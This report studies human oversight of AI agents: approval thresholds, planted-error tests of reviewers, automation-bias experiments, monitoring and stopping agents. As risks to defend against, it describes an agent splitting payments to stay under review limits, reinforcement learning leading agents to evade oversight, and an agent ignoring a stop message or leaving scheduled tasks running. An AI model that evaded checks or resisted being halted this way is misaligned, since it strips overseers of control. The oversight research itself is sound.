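Average losses are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose one payment in 100 million triggers a fault that destroys the retailer's accounts and costs it $50 million. If reviewers catch 70% of these faults, reviewing a payment would prevent an average loss of 35 cents from this fault, so a $4 review would not be worthwhile. But the retailer cannot know that the fault is so rare, because at 2,000 payments a day it would take 137 years to make 100 million payments.

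After a full year without the fault, the retailer could be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one payment in 243,000. (If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.) If the fault were that common, reviewing a payment would prevent an average loss of about $144, and the retailer should review every payment. Even a correct average would mislead, because a company can survive 50,000 losses of $1,000 spread over many years but perhaps not a single loss of $50 million. A fixed rule that prevents the agent from causing the disaster is better. If the agent cannot write to the accounts database, the retailer does not need to estimate how often the agent would destroy it.

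The formula also leaves out harm to outsiders unless the company chooses to count it. If the agent wrongly withholds $900 from a self-employed electrician, the retailer loses nothing and may earn interest, while the electrician misses a rent payment. *L* should therefore include everybody's losses, much as a court weighs harm to other people when it decides whether a company took reasonable care. A company has little reason to do this voluntarily, so a contract or regulator may need to impose a fixed rule, such as requiring a person to approve any refusal to pay a small supplier.

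Human review of some decisions should not depend on whether it costs less than the mistakes it would prevent. A bank might find that wrongly refused borrowers rarely complain, and that reviewing refusals costs more than handling the complaints. The borrowers would still be entitled to a fair decision. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from a forum of four UK regulators, says that UK data protection law requires human supervision when a system uses personal information to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and that the people involved must really be able to step in.

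X0PA, a recruitment software company that IMDA describes, leaves both shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters. But a recruiter who looks only at the agent's top twenty candidates cannot notice that it misjudged the twenty-first, so someone should also read a sample of the low-ranked applications.

An agent can also stay below a review threshold by splitting a large action into small ones. At the retailer, it could pay a $10,000 invoice in ten instalments of $1,000, none of which would go to a reviewer. A fraudster might ask for this, or the agent might do it because small payments go through faster. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding success, could lead agents to evade oversight.

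Cumulative limits count related actions together. For example, once a retailer's unreviewed payments to one account reach $1,143 in a week, a person could review the next payment before it is sent. A fraudster could still open fifty accounts and collect $1,000 through each, so the retailer also needs a daily limit on total payments to new accounts. The limits should apply to all its agents combined, since otherwise two agents could split a payment to stay under them. The same method works for emails sent or records changed.

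Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a limit of this kind for an agent that runs its monthly payroll. According to IMDA, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer before each run at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each action against the director's limits and blocks any that exceed them. A cap on the total would not stop an agent from sending the right total to the wrong people, so a payroll agent also needs a limit for each employee.

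### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to match the systems' risks, autonomy and context of use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists what overseers should be able to do: understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, watch for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), disregard or override the output, and stop the system safely.

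Article 14 sets no amounts and specifies prior approval for only one kind of action. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, such as by recognising a face in a crowd, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. For an agent that screens job applicants, the developer and deployer have to work out for themselves which decisions should wait for a person's approval. Like the Act's rules on logs, Article 14 will not apply to such agents until December 2027. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues noted that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

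A planned European standard should provide more detail. VDE, a German engineering association, says it will cover oversight measures taken by deployers and the skills that overseers need. The drafters have since given human oversight its own part, which BSI, the British standards body, released as a draft on 30 July 2026 under the title *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). According to the abstract of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, this part is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, so it may answer only some of the questions that a deployer like the manufacturer has.

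International standards currently offer little more. ISO/IEC 38507:2022 advises a company's board to make sure that oversight is appropriate to the risks and that automated systems operate within acceptable bounds, according to extracts in a database run by Unified Compliance. That is sensible but would not help anyone choose between $1,000 and $50,000. ISO/IEC (2025) has drafted guidance specifically on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, for all kinds of organisations. The German consultation on the draft closed on 16 February 2026, and the final version does not seem to have been published yet.

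Singapore's framework is the most practical of these documents, although it is only guidance. It describes four degrees of human involvement:

- The agent proposes each action, and a person approves it.
- The agent and a person work together, and the agent asks for approval at significant steps.
- The agent works alone and asks for approval only at critical steps or after a failure.
- The agent needs no approval, although someone may audit its work later.

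IMDA recommends that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users may add their own limits. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the company can require reviewers to give written reasons.

But IMDA lists payments as an example of irreversible actions. Read literally, this would require the retailer to approve all 2,000 payments a day. Elsewhere, the framework gives a payment above a preset amount as an example of a critical step, which is more workable. It does not explain how to choose the amount, so a company still needs a calculation like the one above.

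The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) describes five levels of autonomy. A "tool" does only what someone asks at that moment, and an "assistant" plans a few steps but leaves the user to carry them out. An "operator" completes a limited task once someone has authorised it. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work by itself but needs approval for high-impact decisions, while an "autonomous actor" makes decisions and manages resources with little human help. In March 2026 the DRCF called the two highest levels mostly theoretical. That soon looked dated, because the system that broke into Hugging Face in July carried out thousands of actions that no person directed.

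The levels are useful for describing an agent but do not determine how closely to supervise it. The payment agent and an agent that submits expense claims are both operators, but a mistake by the payment agent could cost far more. DRCF says companies should define clear thresholds for seeking approval. It also warns of "consent fatigue", in which users tire of reading requests and agree to them automatically. The paper is not a statement of policy. Some companies that DRCF consulted wanted regulators to focus on an agent's results, because monitoring every step would be impractical.

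### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has tried a staged design, in which review starts strict and loosens as an AI builds a record. In October 2026 the state allowed the company Nolla Health to use an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the pilot's three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which reduces the possible harm from the start.

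The pilot therefore moves the same kind of action from prior approval to later review as uncertainty falls. But if the physician found no serious errors among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and even after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for an acne cream but not for a drug that can stop someone's heart. The weekly sample also has to be large enough to reveal a change in the AI's error rate. If the rate rose to 2%, a sample of 50 prescriptions would contain only one error on average.

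The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months from the day the service opens. Nolla must follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and any change to the protocol needs written approval signed by all parties. The company therefore cannot relax the physician's checks on its own, even if they become expensive. It also may not disclaim liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes.

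An earlier Utah pilot, which allows software from a company called Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions, counts cases by drug class. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class before the software can renew drugs of that class by itself, and then check about 10% at random. This prevents a good record with one kind of medicine from reducing the checks on another. Nolla's count is by patient, so if most of the first 100 patients received the same cream, the physician would have learned little about the other treatments.

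The stricter count probably takes longer to complete. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines, and that doctors were still involved in every renewal seven months after it began. The slow progress could count against the design, but it could also count in its favour, since the state has not loosened the checks merely because time has passed.

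Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls Utah's approach to AI prescribing a flawed playbook and urges caution even about renewals, which can look like a modest step. One reason is that a patient's health may have changed since the original prescription. A doctor might notice something the patient did not think to mention, but the software could miss it, and so could a reviewer who sees only what the patient told the software. A design that relaxes review in stages should therefore specify in advance what error rate allows the next stage to begin, how reviewers will find errors, and what result would restore the stricter checks.

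### Approving actions or setting limits in advance

All these schemes combine approval of single actions with limits that people set beforehand, and there are serious arguments for each method. Someone who approves an action can consider facts that nobody thought of when writing the rules. An accountant might know that a supplier went bankrupt yesterday, or think it odd that a cleaning company has sent a bill for steel. Approval also takes little work when decisions are few and important. Bank of Singapore, for example, uses agents to draft memos on where its customers' wealth came from, and its staff do the final validation of each memo.

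Limits save the time that approvals take, and they can also prevent harm that individual approvals might miss. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. The agent might politely decline one student's request after another until the leader had no time set aside for students. No single refusal would look wrong, so she might miss the harm even if she approved them one at a time.

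Baum and colleagues argue that the priorities an AI agent is meant to follow have to be in writing, because the agent will not reliably pick them up at work. A human assistant absorbs an organisation's values over time, and a manager can ask whether the assistant has understood them. Their example is a self-driving car that brakes and changes lanes correctly but ignores its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. A supervisor who judged each manoeuvre separately could miss this.

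When software enforces limits on an agent, they work even if nobody is paying attention. IMDA warns that an agent may "forget" rules found only in its written instructions. Limits can also make some approvals unnecessary. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, let its programmers run coding agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where some commands can do little damage. There, the agents could run those commands without constantly asking for permission.

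But limits give little protection against harm that nobody foresaw, and a long list of them may make the company feel safer than it is. Baum and colleagues identify four points at which the method can fail, all of which could occur at the manufacturer. The company might choose a bad limit, such as €50,000. It might choose a good one but word or configure it incorrectly. The agent might not comply with the limit, or the head of accounts might never check the results.

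Approvals and limits are harder to tell apart in practice. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, asks its user for permission before it changes files, and that permission lasts until the end of the session. Permission to run a command can be permanent, so a single click can set a limit for the future. The user may not realise how much that click allowed. To reduce this risk, CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

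The case for limits is stronger when an agent makes thousands of similar payments, because limits cap the total loss and let reviewers concentrate on unusual payments. Approval is better for decisions that are rare, irreversible or important to someone's rights. The retailer would need both a daily limit on payments to new accounts and a person to approve the first payment to each account.

The company also has to decide what happens when the agent asks for approval and nobody answers. IMDA advises denying the action by default. That is right for paying an invoice, because a supplier can usually wait until morning. Denial could be dangerous if an agent asks to close a valve on a leaking gas pipe, so the pipeline operator should decide in advance that the agent may close the valve by itself and that only a person may reopen it.

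## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

An approval threshold protects a company only if reviewers notice the agent's mistakes. The retailer's $1,143 threshold was based on a reviewer catching 70% of wrong payments. In recent experiments, people usually caught fewer than half of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI's work, and in the largest test they caught about one in seven. At the one-in-seven rate, the retailer's $4 check would pay for itself only on payments above about $5,900.

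### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the payment agent asks the accountant to approve €20,000 to a supplier's new bank account. She needs enough time to check the request, perhaps ten minutes to phone the supplier. She needs to see the old account number and the email that led to the change, because the agent's summary may include only that the invoice matches the order. She also has to know enough about payment fraud to find the change suspicious. If she refuses, the payment has to stay blocked until someone resolves her doubt, and the refusal must not count against her. If her manager measures how many payments she clears an hour and complains whenever a supplier has to wait, she will learn to approve payments despite her doubts.

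Even a little extra effort can discourage people from rejecting an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. So if approving a payment takes one click and refusing it takes a form, a company should expect reviewers to approve too many payments.

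### How often reviewers catch errors

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer may act on an agent's wrong advice, such as a false assurance that new bank details are genuine, or miss a problem because the agent did not flag it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills. Each used a coding agent to write six small functions. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two failed the automatic checks, and two passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants still fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that had passed the checks, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

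Reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more. Skill seemed to matter, as beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

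*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%, or about one in seven) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests.

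The testers worked in a test environment, so none of their own files were at risk, and they knew they were being evaluated. Real users might take more care with a company's live database. Low stakes are a less likely explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes did not change during a session, but people who clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic also sells the automated check that it recommends in place of these approvals.

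Subject experts did somewhat better in *EduPanel* (2026), where they reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors (55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Training in AI does not fully protect people from being misled by its mistakes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received sound suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the group that received the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result among 223 health professionals. Correct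 AI advice helped them a great deal, but they did worse with incorrect advice than with none.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an older experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were right only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was correct.

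Such results may not carry over to ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who judged matters they had no stake in, such as whether an offender would commit another crime. The bias was much weaker or absent in the studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. But the radiologists were also experts, reading the kind of image they read at work.

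*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also found that some groups resist wrong advice better than others. This matters to armies that use AI to suggest targets, as Israel has done with its Lavender system. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

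The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the chances of this were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot show this. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

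### What approval records reveal

Most of the field data on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code then asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session.

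Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work between one user message and the next.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that people stop approving each step and start watching the work, intervening when needed. That is plausible, but an interruption does not mean that the user caught an error. In 32% of interruptions users supplied missing information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of programmers, suggests that people who watch an agent and interrupt it read its permission requests less closely. For example, they might notice that the agent is building the wrong feature but miss a command that deletes the customer database.

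Anthropic estimates that a human was in the loop in some way for 73% of the actions taken by agents that other companies build on its models. Claude made this estimate from the text of each request, without seeing the rest of the customer's system. Even when a person is present, they may not be checking anything. Nearly half the actions were software engineering, while finance, customer service and other office work each made up no more than a few per cent. The data is therefore little evidence of how closely people watch an agent that pays invoices.

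By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests. Anthropic infers that many of them click without reading. The test with planted commands supports this, but the approval rate alone does not. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user might refuse all 10, plus 20 harmless ones, while a careless user might refuse 30 harmless requests and approve every dangerous one. Both would approve 97%. To tell them apart, the company would need to know which requests users should have refused.

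The rate also leaves out actions that users were never asked to approve. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and most of those rules allowed practically anything.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, 105 of which involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched approvals off, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't be used to estimate how often review prevented one.

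### The moral crumple zone

People who miss an error may take the blame for it even if most others would have missed it too. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person has little control over the system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

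On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing how it classified her and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

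Vasquez had been looking down at her phone. The NTSB named this the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a system that usually works.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

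Elish's term does not fit Vasquez perfectly, because she had the means and the time to brake. It was fair to hold her accountable for what she did. But Uber had given one person a monotonous job that people do badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed her phone, and switched off a system that might have braked for her. Several people at Uber made those choices, and none of them faced a criminal charge.

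The legal scholar Melanie Fink raises a related objection to the EU's rules on human oversight. She argues that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", who absorbs legal responsibility that would otherwise fall on the organisations that built the system or chose to use it. Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to keep overseers aware of automation bias, but the physicians with 20 hours of AI training were presumably aware of it and were still misled. A company could appoint a trained overseer, cite the Act, and blame that person for errors that few people would catch. Deployers must give overseers authority and support, but these will help only if regulators ask how many errors a person in that job can realistically catch.

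### Measuring and improving reviewers

A company can test whether human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes by planting errors for them to find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for AI developers, whose agents now do much of the companies' own research. Staff would hide flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a backdoor in a code change, and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They would also measure how long it took to flag, review and fix a problem. Airports have used a similar method for years, inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage.

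The retailer could add 50 fake payments containing errors to the payments its reviewer checks over a few months. If the reviewer caught 35 of them, the true catch rate would probably lie between 56% and 81%. The payment system must be unable to send the fake payments, and the errors have to resemble the ones the retailer fears, because someone who notices a wrong total may still overlook a changed account number. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the catch rate ranged from 8% for one hidden fault to 75% for another.

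The retailer should also count false alarms, since a reviewer could catch every planted error by refusing every payment. At the 10% false-alarm rate in *EduPanel*, a reviewer who handled 200 payments a day would hold up about 20 good ones. The results also protect the reviewer, because the retailer can hardly treat one miss as misconduct if its own tests show that its staff miss most changes of bank details.

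Feedback from such tests may help. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had done. The share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, but practice may explain part of the rise, because there was no comparison group without feedback. A visible failure seemed to make people alert only briefly. When a hidden fault came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct solution came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These samples are small, but they suggest that planting an error every week would help more than testing once a year.

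Limiting the reviewer's workload should also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who receives five requests with one who receives hundreds. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a system that asks for more approvals can be less safe than one that asks for fewer. The retailer's reviewer checks 200 payments in just under seven hours. Attention seemed to drop sharply after 50 permission requests, but nobody has shown that it does so after 50 payments. The retailer could test this by planting errors early and late in the day, and could split the work between two people if the reviewer catches fewer of the late ones.

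Another remedy is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this reduced people's reliance on the AI. An accountant could look up the supplier's account number in the signed contract and type it in before the screen shows the agent's version. This works well for a short answer she can find herself. It would make little sense for a programmer, who would have to write the code before reading the agent's.

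Adding a second reviewer looks powerful on paper. If two people each caught 70% of errors, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 91%. In practice, people with the same screen and the same training are likely to miss the same things, and each may assume that the other will look properly. A second check works best if it fails in different cases from the first. Anthropic ran its automated check, called auto mode, on the same dangerous commands that it showed to the testers, with these results:

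| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone stopped 937 commands, or 89%. Adding the testers would have raised the total to 943. The testers refused 14% of all the commands but only about 5% of the 116 that auto mode allowed, which were the ones where the company would most have needed them.

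The programmer Willison (2026) agrees, in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that constant requests don't keep people safe. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Reviewers might also do better with fewer, more informative requests. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. They may have stronger opinions about plans, but they are at least reading them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that an agent should confirm a task's goal and scope before it begins, and that teams should check the agent's actions separately from the code it wrote.

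A clearer display can help people find an agent's errors faster without making their judgments much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In their first study, 12 people supervised the agent while it worked out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers later built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's method looked reasonable. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

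There is better evidence for warnings about specific answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a study in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained serious errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice. The light showed them which advice to check, and it was based on the average rating from three language models of different families rather than one model's rating of its own advice. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, although the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The retailer could similarly use a separate program to flag payments to recently changed accounts.

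### When people make the result worse

These remedies assume that a good reviewer improves on the machine, which is sometimes false. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave one group of physicians access to GPT-4 and another group only the usual reference sources. According to Sánchez, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, no real improvement on the 74% scored by those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. However, the cases were written summaries, and with a real patient a physician also has to decide what to ask and what to examine.

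In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. If the AI is better than the reviewer, the reviewer can make the result worse by overruling correct decisions. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

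Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than that from the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and may have differed in other ways.

Breast screening shows that people and AI can also do better together. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, some had their mammograms read by two radiologists, as usual. For the others, an AI sorted the images so that most needed only one reader and the riskiest got two, but radiologists still made the decisions. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual practice. They did 44% less reading work, with no increase in cancers appearing between screenings.

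Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to catch mistakes. Sánchez reviews a study of doctors who had started using AI routinely in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4% before they started using it. The study had no control group, so other changes may explain the fall. A company that depends on its accountants to spot fraud should still have them process some payments without AI.

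A law that only requires a person to approve each action could reduce safety if the approvals replace a better automated check or wear out the reviewers. In a 2022 paper on oversight of government algorithms, the legal scholar Ben Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, public bodies should have to show evidence that people can do the oversight a policy expects of them. The same rule would suit companies. A deployer could plant errors and compare the results with and without the reviewer. If the reviewer added nothing, the deployer could rely on automated checks and fixed limits instead, and have people test those.

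Reviews that protect someone's rights, such as reviews of refused loans, should remain even if they catch few errors. Planting errors also tests reviewers only on mistakes that somebody thought of. To find other mistakes, the company needs someone who has no queue of payments to approve and has time to read a sample of the agent's ordinary work.

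## Monitoring, renewed approval and stopping an agent

A company approves an agent based on tests of one model with particular tools, permissions, users and instructions. Within months, some of these have usually changed, and the agent may have stored hundreds of notes that influence its later work, so the approval no longer describes the agent the company is running.

To keep an approval current, the company has to go through a cycle that starts with staff monitoring the agent. When certain signs of trouble set off an alarm, someone restricts or halts the agent while others investigate, and the company reports what happened to anyone affected and to any regulator that requires it. Somebody then decides whether the agent may go back to work and on what terms. DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. Similarly, after a serious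 failure, someone outside the department that uses the agent should agree to the restart, because a head of accounts with 3,000 unpaid invoices has a strong reason to think the problem is solved.

### Setting an alarm

The retailer's monthly check of 800 small payments normally finds about three errors. If the retailer set an alarm at six errors, it would get a false alarm about once every 15 months, which is tolerable. But if the agent's error rate doubled, the alarm would go off in only about half of the following months. A fivefold rise would almost certainly set it off, but only once the month's results were in, and by then the agent could have got about 1,100 payments wrong.

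The retailer therefore needs faster signals too, such as complaints from suppliers, a jump in payments per hour, or a run of changes to bank details. Blocked attempts by the agent to use a permission it doesn't have are especially useful, because they can reveal a problem before anyone has lost anything. Some signals should restrict the agent automatically, for example by lowering its approval threshold until someone finds the cause.

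OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. The company limits this by monitoring in stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions. The retailer cannot see inside the developer's model, but it could use similar stages, with simple rules checking every payment, a second program examining the unusual ones, and a person reviewing whatever that program cannot explain.

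### Changes that reopen an approval

The company should list in advance which changes require renewed approval, since people in a hurry tend to think their own change is minor.

| Change | Why the old tests may not hold | What to do before normal use resumes |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It may read the same instructions differently | Repeat all the tests |
| New tool | It may be dangerous in combination with an existing one, as email was with access to the bank | Test the tools together |
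| New permission | The worst possible mistake may be bigger | Update the delegation record and recalculate the approval threshold |
| New user group | Its members make different requests and may have no right to some of the data | Test typical requests and check who can see what |
| New setting or standing instruction | A change meant for one task may affect others | Repeat the tests for every task it could affect |
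| Rise in errors | Something has changed, even if nobody touched the agent | Find the cause first, then test the remedy |

The retailer can't test a new model it doesn't know about, so its contract should require the developer to announce updates and keep the old version available for a while. The approval should also have an expiry date, because twenty small changes can add up to a different agent even if none seemed worth a review.

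OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under California's law on advanced AI and the EU AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must update the framework if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, and must review it at least every 12 months. Armed forces may likewise need to review a weapon again after modifying it.

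If every change required weeks of paperwork, staff would postpone security fixes or stop reporting changes. A company can avoid this by automating most of the tests and allowing urgent fixes immediately, as long as people supervise the agent more closely until the tests are finished.

### A model update at the retailer

Suppose the developer announces that a new model will replace the current one in four weeks. The agent's owner at the retailer tests the new version in a closed copy of the payment system, using 1,000 old invoices for which she knows the right result. The new version gets 12 wrong, compared with 5 for the old one. With a sample of this size, the new version's true error rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 2.1%, so it might be almost as good as the old version or have about four times the old one's error rate.

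The owner plans for the worse figure. Reviewing a payment is now worthwhile above $4 ÷ (0.021 × 0.7), or about $272, instead of $1,143, by the formula for approval thresholds. If 600 of the 2,000 daily payments are above that, reviewing them takes 20 hours a day, up from just under seven. She needs to borrow two colleagues or delay the update. She also sends the new version fake emails with false bank details, because it may be easier to deceive even if it reads invoices well.

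After 20 working days, the reviewers have checked 12,000 payments and found 50 wrong ones. If they catch 70% of errors, there were about 71, a rate of 0.6%. The formula now gives a threshold of about $950, and the owner can renew the approval at that limit. She should first check that the error rate is similar for smaller payments, and plant some errors to see whether the reviewers still catch 70%, because the new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

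New evidence about an agent can justify closer supervision even if the agent hasn't changed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming Astra model might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. It had already required monitoring whenever it trained or tested such a model with tools, and it extended that requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

### What a usable stop requires

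Someone has to be on duty to respond to alarms whenever the agent is working, including overnight if the retailer's agent pays invoices then. Like the owner, the person on duty must be able to halt the agent without asking anyone, and must not be penalized for a halt that turns out to be unnecessary. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert.

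Staff must be able to cancel the agent's tokens and keys at the bank and the authorisation server, which the agent doesn't control, because it might misread or ignore a message telling it to stop. If the agent shares a key with the payroll software, cancelling the key also stops the wages, so the person on duty will hesitate. Staff also have to look for accounts and scheduled tasks the agent has created, since these may keep working without it.

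Stopping an agent can leave actions half finished. If the agent stops after marking an invoice as paid but before sending the money, the supplier gets nothing and the ledger shows no debt. If it stops after sending the money but before recording the payment, it may pay again when it restarts. The retailer can prevent the duplicate payment by giving each invoice a unique reference and having the payment system reject repeats. To catch the missed payment, someone has to compare the ledger with the bank's records before the agent restarts.

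An agent may also stop because of a decision made outside the business that uses it. DeBardeleben recounts that when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, the company briefly suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Any business that relied on them needed another way to do the work during the suspension.

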